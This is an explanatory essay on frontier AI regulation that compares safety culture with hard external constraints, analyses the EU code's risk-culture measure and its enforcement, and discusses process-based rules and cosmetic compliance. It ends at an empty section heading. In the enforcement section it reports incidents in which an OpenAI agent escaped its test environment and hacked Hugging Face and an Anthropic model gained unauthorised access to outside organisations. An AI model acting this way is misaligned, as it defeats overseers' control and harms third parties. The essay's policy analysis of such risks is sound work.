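# Hard external constraints versus safety culture in the regulation of frontier AI

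## What counts as a culture-based rule and what counts as a hard constraint

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws and policies that governments aim at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists severe dangers that such models could pose, including letting a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon and evading human control. A government can try to reduce these dangers by working on a developer's safety culture (or risk culture), which is the shared habits, incentives and expectations that determine how people in the company notice, report and act on danger. It can also impose hard external constraints, which are limits set outside the company and enforceable against it whatever its managers believe or intend. The usual examples are licences, compulsory tests,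 liability for damage and caps on computing power.

To see the difference, suppose a developer plans to release a model next week, and its safety team reports doubts that the model is safe. The team has no proof, but some of its tests gave odd results that would take another month to sort out.

If everything depends on culture, nobody outside the company has a say. The outcome depends on whether the engineer who saw the odd results wrote them down, whether her manager reported them to senior staff, whether anyone's bonus depends on the launch date, and whether the chief executive has ever delayed a launch for safety. Two companies with the same model and the same test results could decide differently.

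Under a licensing law, the company may not release the model until a regulator gives permission, so even a chief executive determined to launch has to wait. But the law covers only what its drafters thought to include. If the licence depends on a fixed set of tests and the model has passed them, the launch is legal, and the team's doubt has no effect unless somebody inside the company chooses to act on it.

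In the spring of 2024, members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol for catastrophic risks so that the company could launch GPT-4o in May, according to three people quoted in a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and it completed the tests in a single week, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) sets a written limit, under which the company can deploy only models that score "medium" or below for risk once safeguards are in place. But no outside body could require OpenAI to take enough time to determine the score. A White House spokeswoman said that President Biden expected companies to keep their voluntary promises on testing.

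Such doubts persist. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described a dangerously widening gap between AI's power and human control over it.

### Safety culture after Chernobyl

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, an expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in a report on the disaster, INSAG-1, but did not define it. Five years later, the group defined it in INSAG-4, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that, as an overriding priority, "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by ...". This requires management to provide clear responsibilities, adequate staffing and rewards that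 do not depend on output alone, and individuals to ask questions, forgo shortcuts and report what they find. Safety must be able to override production and project schedules, which was the issue in OpenAI's test week. The group knew that attitudes are hard to inspect, and it predicted that every operator would protest, "But this is what we do already". It therefore proposed looking for visible signs, such as whether staff follow procedures when a quicker method is available and how long safety systems stay out of service. Even so, the IAEA (1998) later admitted that the definition was widely known but its practical application was still poorly explained.

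### Prescriptive, performance-based and process-based rules

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage at which the regulator steps in: when a company plans, when it acts, or when its actions affect the rest of society.

A prescriptive rule applies when the company acts, and it names the specific action or safeguard required (Coglianese and Lazer call this "technology-based" regulation). *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of the European Union's AI Act, which sets a standard for the "statistical properties" of the data that developers may use to train certain AI tools. The drawback of such rules is that the regulator has to know the right safeguard in advance. Coglianese and Crum imagine a ban on racial variables in AI models, which could still fail to prevent discrimination because a model can learn to discriminate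 using postal codes instead.

A performance-based rule requires a result and leaves the method to the company. Coglianese and Crum think it reasonable to hold an AI-assisted braking system to the same test as any other car brake. Such a rule works only if the regulator can measure the result. Stopping distance is easy to measure, but the safety of a general-purpose model is much harder because people use it in so many ways that no single test covers them all. OpenAI's "medium" limit has the form of a performance-based rule, although the company wrote it for itself.

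A process-based rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based, applies at the planning stage and requires the company to study its own risks and decide how to control them. American meat and poultry plants have worked under such a rule since the Department of Agriculture issued it in 1996. Each plant must identify the points in its production line where it can stop contamination, set its own limit at each point, and say what it will do when a reading exceeds that limit. The nearest AI equivalent is the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, a developer writes its own safety framework, which must include its criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable and the safeguards it would need as risks rise from one tier to the next. The developer must confirm the framework at least two weeks before putting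 the model on the market.

Culture comes before any of these stages. A company can write an excellent plan and then ignore it, and INSAG-4 made the same point about reactor operators, that sound procedures are not enough if staff carry them out mechanically. A culture-based rule is therefore one that targets the habits behind the plan. The European code has such a measure, on "healthy risk culture". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, highlights examples from it that include the tone leaders set and internal reporting channels that staff use and that get a proper response.

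Licensing and liability are both hard constraints. Licensing bans an activity for anyone without the government's permission. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) treats it as a form of prescriptive regulation, though a licence's conditions can also concern results or plans. Liability concerns results, because it makes a company pay for harm after it happens.

A cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, restricts an input. Coglianese and Lazer accept that an input can stand in for a result if it reliably predicts that result, as fuel burned predicts carbon dioxide emissions. Compute predicts danger less reliably because, as Anderljung and colleagues note, better data and algorithms can also make a model one of the most capable. A cap also differs from a threshold like the one in the AI Act. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25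 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk and extra duties follow, but the threshold does not prohibit training such a model.

### What a rule is about, and whether anyone can enforce it

Whether a rule covers habits, procedures, results or inputs is a separate question from what happens to a company that breaks it. In arguments about AI policy, people tend to conflate the two by using "culture" to mean soft and "limit" to mean hard.

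OpenAI's deployment limit is self-regulation, meaning a standard that a company writes and polices itself, even though it sets a clear threshold of "medium" or below. OpenAI wrote the limit, did the scoring, and faced no legal penalty if it changed its mind. The European measure on risk culture is tied to binding law, even though it sounds soft and signing the code is optional, because the code exists to help developers show that they meet the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer that signs the code and then ignores the culture measure weakens its own evidence that it is obeying the law.

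Legal force also comes in degrees. A Massachusetts law requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan. But as Coglianese and Lazer point out, firms do not have to carry the plans out. A meat plant has less discretion, because inspectors can find it in violation if its plan falls short of the government's requirements or if it ships contaminated food. Both rules are binding and process-based, but a firm that wanted to do the minimum would find the Massachusetts law much easier to satisfy.

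Even when the law sets a penalty, the regulator has to prove a breach, and how hard that is depends a good deal on the rule's wording. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from broad principles ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") to specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. A legal duty to have a healthy safety culture would sit near the broad end. A regulator would probably struggle to prove that a company had broken it, unless the law also named visible signs of such a culture, like those INSAG-4 proposed.

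It can also be hard to tell from outside whether a rule is voluntary. In August 2026 the White House reviewed with leading developers a framework for vetting frontier models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that companies may choose whether to take part and that the White House does not plan to publish the details. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that critics already call the framework a licensing regime. The critics have a point if staying out puts companies at enough of a disadvantage, even if participation remains legally voluntary.

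The table places the main instruments on both scales, by their formal legal status.

| Instrument | What it is about | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| European code: risk-culture measure | Habits | Optional code, used to show compliance with a binding law |
| European code: safety framework | Procedures | Optional code, used to show compliance with a binding law |
| California's law on published safety plans | Procedures | State law |
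| Anthropic's scaling policy (its own safety framework) | Procedures and results | The company's promise |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Procedures | A public pledge with no legal penalty |
| White House vetting framework, August 2026 | Results | The company's choice to take part |
| Licensing and compulsory testing | Results, plus any procedures the licence names | A legal ban until the government gives permission |
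| Liability for catastrophic harm | Results | Court judgments after the harm |
| Cap on training compute | Inputs | Law if a legislature enacts it, otherwise a pledge |
| Industry-run regulator | Whatever its rulebook covers | Legal powers granted by the government |

An instrument can move from one category to another. Twelve companies had published voluntary safety frameworks by December 2025, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that these frameworks informed binding rules in the European Union, California and New York. The binding rules cover much the same subjects as the frameworks.

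### The main positions

One camp would leave safety mainly to the developers, because they think developers know their models best and that rules written by outsiders would slow useful work and soon be out of date. The September 2026 accord takes this approach. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that six companies promised the White House "robust internal controls" and independent audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms in part as "police yourselves".

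Supporters of hard constraints argue that developers will drop good habits when a rival is about to launch, so the limits have to come from outside and carry penalties. Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called industry self-regulation an important first step but unlikely to be enough. They discussed giving a public authority the power to punish violations or to license models.

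Others think that culture and rules depend on each other, because a regulator relies on people inside the company to report what they see, and those people are safer speaking up when the law protects them. The IAEA took this view of nuclear power in 1991. It said that legislation sets the national basis for safety culture, and that regulators should make their requirements clear but not so prescriptive that operators stop taking responsibility for themselves.

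## The European code's call for a healthy risk culture

Article 55 of the AI Act is the binding law behind the European code's culture measure. It applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models above its compute threshold. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article does not mention culture and gives little detail on how to meet these requirements.

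The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), published on 10 July 2025, divides the duties on safety and security into ten commitments. The eighth concerns who inside the company is responsible for risk and includes Measure 8.3, on risk culture.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance with the Act another way. But the code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by Article 55 and must prove compliance in its own way. It is not required to have a healthy risk culture as such, although it might struggle to show good risk management without one.

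The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, but not simply for breaking the code. To punish a signatory for a bad culture, it would probably have to show that the culture led to a failure under Article 55, such as underestimating a risk because nobody passed on a worrying test result.

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the smaller companies probably make no model that falls under Article 55, so the safety chapter changes little for them. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it accepted the culture measure but must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*.

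### The seven indicators in Measure 8.3

Under Measure 8.3, signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture" and take "appropriate measures" to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The second commitment covers only people with assigned responsibilities, such as a board's risk committee, a head of research or a chief risk officer. An engineer who runs a test and sees an odd result may not be one of them, so the general duty to promote a healthy culture is the part that matters for her. The code illustrates this duty with seven "examples of indicators". The code does not specify how a regulator should check them, but the likely evidence and the ways to get around it are not hard to work out.

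The first indicator is the tone that leaders set, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act against model developers, could ask for internal messages and board minutes from the weeks before a launch. One email a year from the chief executive would formally satisfy the indicator. The minutes would be better evidence because they would show whether leaders still raised safety when it threatened the schedule.

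The next element is "clear communication and challenge" of decisions about systemic risk. The evidence for it would be written objections to past launches and the replies they received. A company could add a box for objections to its launch form and never delay a launch because of one.

The third indicator concerns incentives, and whether the staff who assess risk are independent enough to do so without bias. A regulator could examine bonus terms, promotion criteria and reporting lines, and should look for risk assessors whose pay depends on the release date. A company might list safety among its performance goals but give it almost no weight, or set up an independent risk team that depends on the product division for computing time.

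The fourth indicator is that anonymous surveys find staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework. To check this, the AI Office would need the survey questions, the response rates and the results for each team over several years. A company-wide average can hide the answers of a frightened safety team of thirty if the other two thousand respondents are contented people in sales and engineering.

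To meet the fifth, staff must actively use internal reporting channels and the company must act appropriately on what they report. A log of reports would be the obvious evidence, but a year without reports could mean either that nothing went wrong or that staff were afraid to speak up. A company could also close every report within a week by marking it "reviewed" without acting on it. The regulator would have to pick some reports and trace what happened to each.

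The sixth is the easiest to check. The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes it easy to find. A dated email and a web page would prove both, but they don't show whether workers trust the policy.

The last indicator is that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. Examples of retaliation include dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment. A regulator could compare the careers of people who reported with those of their colleagues, read severance agreements and interview former staff. A company with an excellent written policy could still deny a promotion to someone who reported and give an ordinary-sounding reason. The indicator also gives little help to someone who complained only to a manager, and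 its wording does not make clear whether people who go to the press are protected.

The code calls these indicators "examples" and puts "and/or" before the last, so a company that lacks one does not automatically breach the measure. Its lawyers could argue that two or three are enough, or that it promotes a good culture by means not on the list. Under Measure 8.1, on responsibilities, a company is presumed to comply if it does everything on a list, which includes giving the monitoring of risk to an executive who does not also run research or products. Measure 8.3 has no such presumption, so the AI Office could find that a company with all seven indicators still has a poor culture. The code's instruction that signatories interpret its measures in light of their purpose supports that reading. On balance, the vagueness probably helps companies more than the regulator, which has to prove a failure.

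The regulator also has to ask for evidence about a company's culture. The code counts its governance commitments, including the one on culture, as part of risk management, and signatories must keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk management and provide this evidence on request. But the report that a company sends the AI Office for each new model has no required section on culture, so nobody outside the company would routinely see a bad survey result.

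### What changed between the third draft and the final text

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) has an earlier version of the measure that is stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

| Subject | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk | Measured and balanced; not inappropriately risk-seeking, risk-ignorant or risk-averse | Reasoned and balanced |
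| Indicators | Five, linked by "or" | Seven, linked by "and/or" |
| Incentives | Include rewards for caution and for flagging risks | Include independence for risk staff; no mention of rewards |
| Recognised shortcut to compliance | International risk standards or NIST's Govern 4 | None in the measure |
| Retaliation | A separate commitment against it | One of the seven examples |
| Yearly notice to workers | The AI Office's mailbox for reports, if one exists | The company's own whistleblower policy |

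The most important change concerns retaliation. The third draft committed signatories outright to not retaliating against any worker who told the authorities about systemic risks. The final text is broader, covering "any person" and listing more forms of retaliation, but it includes non-retaliation only as an example of good culture. The change may have been a side effect of tidying up, since the drafters were also cutting the safety commitments from the sixteen that the European Commission announced with the third draft to ten. Even so, a promise that a regulator could have enforced fairly directly is now only one of several pieces of evidence of a healthy risk culture.

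The law still gives whistleblowers some protection. The code states that Measure 8.3 does not affect the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU law. But the directive may not cover an employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule, and it is much less clear how far it helps an employee in San Francisco. The draft commitment would have covered both. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the AI Office has since launched a whistleblower tool. The third draft would have required signatories to remind workers every year of the office's mailbox for such reports, but the final code has no equivalent.

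The final text is stricter than the third draft about how companies can show compliance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Its Govern 4 section calls for teams committed to a culture that considers and communicates AI risk. It recommends policies that encourage critical thinking and put safety first, and practices for documenting risks, testing systems and sharing information about incidents. Govern 4 is close to the European measure, and both are loosely worded, but American companies face no penalty under the framework for ignoring it. The third draft presumed that a company following Govern 4 also met the European measure. The final measure drops this presumption, although under the code signatories still "may be able to rely on international standards" where these cover the same subjects.

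In notes to the third draft, the drafters explained that some respondents had found the second draft's commitment on responsibility too prescriptive, partly because they took its performance indicators to be compulsory, which the drafters had not intended. The drafters therefore stated the goal and described some ways of meeting it, without ruling out others. They also wanted the commitment to suit companies of different sizes and structures. These aims are reasonable, and they did not come only from supporters of self-regulation. Markus Anderljung, who argued with colleagues in a 2023 paper that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, was a vice-chair of the working group on governance. But the same draft says that measures should resist circumvention and avoid unnecessary proxies, and a staff survey is a proxy that the company designs, runs and interprets.

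### How culture fits with the code's harder duties

Most of the safety chapter is firmer than Measure 8.3. For each main systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must then add a safety margin and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed until it is, which can mean holding the model back or withdrawing it. But the company sets the tiers itself, so it could set them leniently. It also relies on its staff to report results that might put the model in a higher tier, and if the engineer keeps her odd result to herself, nobody will compare it with the tiers.

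Independent external evaluators must also test the model unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already qualified as a safe reference, or the company searched early and still could not find qualified evaluators. Evaluators need enough time, and the code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what suits most risks. A regulator could identify a test period as short as OpenAI's single week for GPT-4o by checking the dates, without judging anyone's attitude. It could also check from budgets whether risk staff received the people, money, information and computing power that Measure 8.2 requires.

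The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are stricter still:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of its secure storage
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights law.

Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, or suspects so with reasonable likelihood. This oddly rewards a company whose staff are slow to pass on bad news, since it gets more time than one whose staff report at once. Samwald and colleagues partly anticipated the problem. They state that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and require companies to keep relevant records before anything goes wrong, because information about the causes is often scattered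 and easily lost.

The code does not let a company with a good culture skip an evaluation or miss a deadline, so culture supports the harder duties and replaces only the old commitment on retaliation. That one change gives some basis to the worry that talk of culture crowds out binding rules, but the rest of the chapter gives little.

Critics have focused more on how much the harder duties depend on what companies choose to disclose. In a joint letter on the third draft, civil-society groups including the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) objected that external assessment applied only to risks that providers had identified themselves. The final code partly addresses this objection by requiring every signatory to consider four risks whatever its own analysis finds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.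 For other risks, including most of those to fundamental rights, the code still relies on each company's own process for identifying them.

An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 made a similar complaint. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three think tanks and researchers including Stuart Russell warned that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. An outsider with enough access could determine whether those claims are true. A company's account of its own culture is harder to verify, so the letter's case for outside checking applies to it even more strongly.

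### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to order a company to reduce risks and to fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, in addition to its powers to demand information and recall models, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Before the powers began, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued that the first months would matter a great deal because they would teach companies whether to treat the code as a serious compliance framework or a voluntary gesture.

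Mätzler reported that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described their contents in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, how they monitor use after release and how they take account of outside safety recommendations. The last question touches on culture, but she did not mention surveys, incentives or internal reporting channels. Measure 8.3 has no public enforcement record so far.

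Two incidents from the summer have drawn most of the attention since. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. According to a Euractiv headline, OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act, so the dispute may be about how quickly it did so.

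On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since the incidents. Good answers would provide some evidence about culture, since a company that learns from its failures has at least one of the habits that Measure 8.3 is meant to encourage.

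*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The code is clearer, because its signatories, including both companies, recognised that they should assess and reduce risks during development, before a model reaches the market. If the exemption holds, however, failing to do so inside a lab may carry no legal penalty.

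## Process rules for rare catastrophes and under-informed regulators

Developers know far more about their models than the AI Office does, so it has to ask them how they manage risk. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) responds to this gap by proposing that the law begin with broad duties, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, while regulators watch closely how developers carry them out. The law would then become more specific as everyone learned more. In practice, much of this would work as a process-based rule, because a developer would comply mainly by writing a safety framework and defending it to the regulator.

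### Why start with broad duties

Schuett and colleagues doubted that anyone outside the companies knew enough in 2024 to write sound prescriptive rules. Developers had only begun to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nobody had settled on good methods for testing them, and experts disagreed widely about which safeguards a given capability called for. Such rules could be wrong from the start and could soon be out of date. Developers have also invented many of the existing safeguards, such as OpenAI's technique of training models on human feedback, and prescriptive rules would give them less reason to invent better ones.

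The proposal does not rely on developers to ensure safety on their own, because competition pushes them to spend too little on it and an accident could cost other people more than the company could ever pay. Schuett and colleagues admit that this problem doesn't clearly favour either broad duties or specific rules, since a company that would interpret a broad duty to suit itself might also game a specific rule, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests. They prefer broad duties largely because they think regulators are better at judging a company's safety practices than at prescribing them.

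A legislature could also punish bad results without regulating methods, but catastrophes are too rare for that to work well. In The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), Cary Coglianese and Thomas Menzies discuss the findings of a US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine committee on industries such as pipelines and offshore oil. They point out that a company can hardly show it has reduced the risk of an event that almost never happens. They therefore see value in requiring companies to run a system for finding and reducing their own risks, particularly where those risks are complex and differ from site to site.

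Coglianese and Lazer had earlier reached a similar conclusion by comparing what different rules cost the government. They found that the theoretical case for process-based rules is strongest where results are costly to measure and where companies differ or their technology keeps changing. Frontier AI seems to fit, because even if the leading developers build similar models, their methods change every few months. However, Coglianese worked on both analyses, so they don't independently confirm each other.

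This argument arrives at process-based rules by elimination. The knowledge gap counts against prescriptive rules, and the rarity of catastrophes counts against performance-based ones. But all three approaches could fail. Coglianese and Lazer call the benefits of process-based rules "just potential" until regulators can get companies to take public goals seriously in their plans and then carry out those plans.

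### The conditions attached to the proposal

Schuett and colleagues would give the regulator a right to information, powers to investigate and perhaps a permanent presence in each developer's offices. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. The regulator would need staff who could find flaws in such an argument, and the authority to make the developer fix them. Independent organisations would also test the models and check that developers had followed their own policies. Because few governments had such a regulator, Schuett and colleagues call for building one urgently.

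These demands would apply only to the few companies at the frontier, which are rich enough to cope with some legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues would accept more detailed rules if good safeguards existed and lawmakers could describe them, if universities or others could develop safeguards as well as the companies can, or if legal certainty became a main goal of policy. They also think that some requirements could already be written as specific rules in 2024, such as a list of the information that developers must report about each model.

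American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, starting with detailed rules and loosening them from the 1990s, after accidents such as Three Mile Island had shown that the rules were burdensome without preventing disasters. But Schuett and colleagues note an important difference: the early regulators knew more than the industry did because the American military had developed nuclear technology first.

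The proposal leaves open how the government should enforce the duties. Schuett and colleagues mention licences, fines, liability and compulsory insurance, and expect a combination. If a safety team gets odd test results a week before a launch, the enforcement method determines who decides whether to go ahead. If the regulator can block the launch until it accepts the safety case, the company in effect needs a licence, however broadly the law words its duty. If the regulator can only comment, the chief executive still decides. "Principles first" is therefore compatible with a hard external constraint, and anyone who cites the proposal as a reason to avoid one is ignoring what it says about enforcement.

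### How little a clean record proves

Suppose every developer has the same chance, p, of causing a catastrophe in any given year, independent of what happens to other developers or in other years. A developer-year is one developer operating for one year. The chance of no catastrophe in n developer-years is then (1 − p)^n.

To find the highest risk that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, set this chance at 5 percent:

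(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. 3/n is the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval, and medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the 3/n shortcut for samples larger than 30. To show that the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000, n has to be about 3,000, which would take ten developers 300 years.

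| Developer-years without a catastrophe | Upper bound on each developer's yearly risk | Time this takes ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 6 in 100 | 5 years |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | 30 years |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 300 years |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 years |

Five years without a catastrophe are therefore just compatible with a yearly risk of 6 percent per developer. At that level, the chance that at least one of the ten developers causes a catastrophe would be roughly 45 percent each year. This is an extreme reading, since an industry that dangerous would get through five years without one only one time in twenty. But a target of 1 in 1,000 a year is not very strict, since ten developers who all met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade.

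The 3/n figure is only an upper bound. The true risk could be far lower, so the figure doesn't show that frontier AI is dangerous. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same difficulty in medicine, where regulatory guidance favours the 3/n rule even though it can make a side effect that no trial participant had look more common than it is. The AI calculation does show that a government relying on the accident record to determine whether the risk is low will wait for centuries, unless a catastrophe happens first.

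For AI, even 3,000 developer-years is probably optimistic. Developers use similar methods, so a flaw that one overlooks may be in several developers' models. Models also become more capable every year, whereas a drug stays the same throughout its trial, so clean years with 2024 models are weak evidence about 2027 models. A clean record also depends on how thoroughly harm is searched for, since a year in which thieves copied a model unnoticed would count as clean.

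The same arithmetic makes it hard to tell whether a process or a culture works. If a careful developer has a yearly risk of catastrophe of 1 in 1,000 and a careless one has a risk of 1 in 50, then after five years the careful developer has a 99.5 percent chance of a clean record, and the careless one still has a 90 percent chance. Similarly, if a new process-based rule halved every developer's yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, one would expect three catastrophes over 3,000 developer-years without the rule and one or two with it, a difference that chance could easily produce or conceal.

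Licences and compulsory tests have this problem too, so it does not favour them over process-based rules. But supporters of process-based rules cannot dismiss regulation by results because disasters are rare and then cite the absence of disasters as proof that their own approach works. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, a chapter of the committee's full report, acknowledges that the effect of regulation on catastrophic risk can be hard to discern. It adds that claims about the merits of different kinds of rule are too often anecdotal.

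### Can a regulator judge a plan it could not write?

The knowledge gap may also undermine the proposal, because a regulator who knows too little to write a good rule may not recognise a bad safety case. Schuett and colleagues reply that judging a safety case is much easier than prescribing rules, and that regulators can bring in independent experts if they lack their own.

Under-informed regulators still seem able to do a good part of the work of checking a developer's safety process. An official who could not design a test for knowledge of biological weapons can still notice that the company ran it only once, on an early version of the model. A regulator can also compare safety cases from five companies, which no single developer is likely to see together, and ask why one company skipped a test that the other four thought necessary.

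A company's omissions are much harder to notice. If the safety team's odd results never reach the safety case, the argument may look sound to every expert who reads it. To find the omission, the regulator needs the raw test results or a conversation with the engineer who ran the tests. The proposal therefore depends heavily on access, without which the regulator sees only the evidence the company chose. Coglianese and Menzies similarly argued in The Regulatory Review that regulators should expect this style of regulation to work less well if they cannot audit and inspect, or if companies lack the capacity to manage their own risks.

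Cruder rules may even be better if the regulator knows far less than the companies it oversees. A minimum testing period, for example, takes little expertise to enforce, and a ban on release until outsiders have tested the model is also fairly easy to police. Both might impose delays that turn out to be unnecessary, but a badly informed regulator could tell whether a company had obeyed.

The phrase "knowledge gap" also covers two situations. Sometimes the company knows something that the regulator does not, such as how a safeguard performed in internal tests. Delegating the decision to the company then makes sense, provided it has a reason to use what it knows. At other times nobody knows, as when a new model shows an ability that its developers did not expect. Schuett and colleagues describe both situations when they say that regulators lack expertise and that the risks are poorly understood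 in general. When nobody knows, a company's plan deserves less deference. The company may still be best placed to find the answer, which is a reason to let it investigate but not necessarily to let it launch the model.

### Cosmetic compliance

Even a regulator with good access can mistake the appearance of risk management for effective risk management. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, studied American laws that reduce or remove a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme. She argued that companies can easily copy the features of such a programme, such as a code of conduct, staff training and a complaints procedure, while courts and regulators struggle to tell whether these work, especially after something has gone wrong. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore reduce or escape liability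 without changing its behaviour. Honest companies adopt the same programmes because they would otherwise face harsh penalties if an employee broke the law.

Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes prevent wrongdoing. More than 90 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, reported having an ethics code. But when one researcher interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies, they could not give specific examples of their company's code changing what they did, and some had never consulted it. Because codes alone are a fairly superficial measure, Krawiec also looked for large studies of the fuller programmes that American sentencing guidelines recommend. She found three, and none showed that the programmes reduced lawbreaking.

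One of the three studies compared companies' compliance programmes with their violations of workplace safety law. Companies whose programmes had more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeated violations, the kinds most likely to involve managers. The researchers speculated that some companies were using the programmes to hide managers' involvement or to limit the company's liability. The violations could also have led to the programmes, since a company that inspectors have caught several times has an obvious reason to set one up. Either way, having a programme was poor evidence that a company obeyed the law.

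Krawiec does not claim that most managers are cynical or that cooperation between government and industry always fails. Her evidence is more than twenty years old, and many of the studies relied on employees' self-reports. The laws she criticised also rewarded companies after a violation, whereas the 2024 proposal would have regulators inspect a developer before a release, which should make faking compliance harder. The record of process-based rules in other industries is also mixed. In environmental protection, for example, Coglianese and Nash judged in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be society's main approach.

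AI is harder to evaluate than the cases Krawiec studied because AI catastrophes are too rare for researchers to count and compare with what companies promised, as they can with workplace safety violations. A developer could publish an impressive safety framework, hold yearly training and survey its staff, and have a clean record for decades whether or not any of this affected its launches.

### Near misses, audits and rules for the known parts

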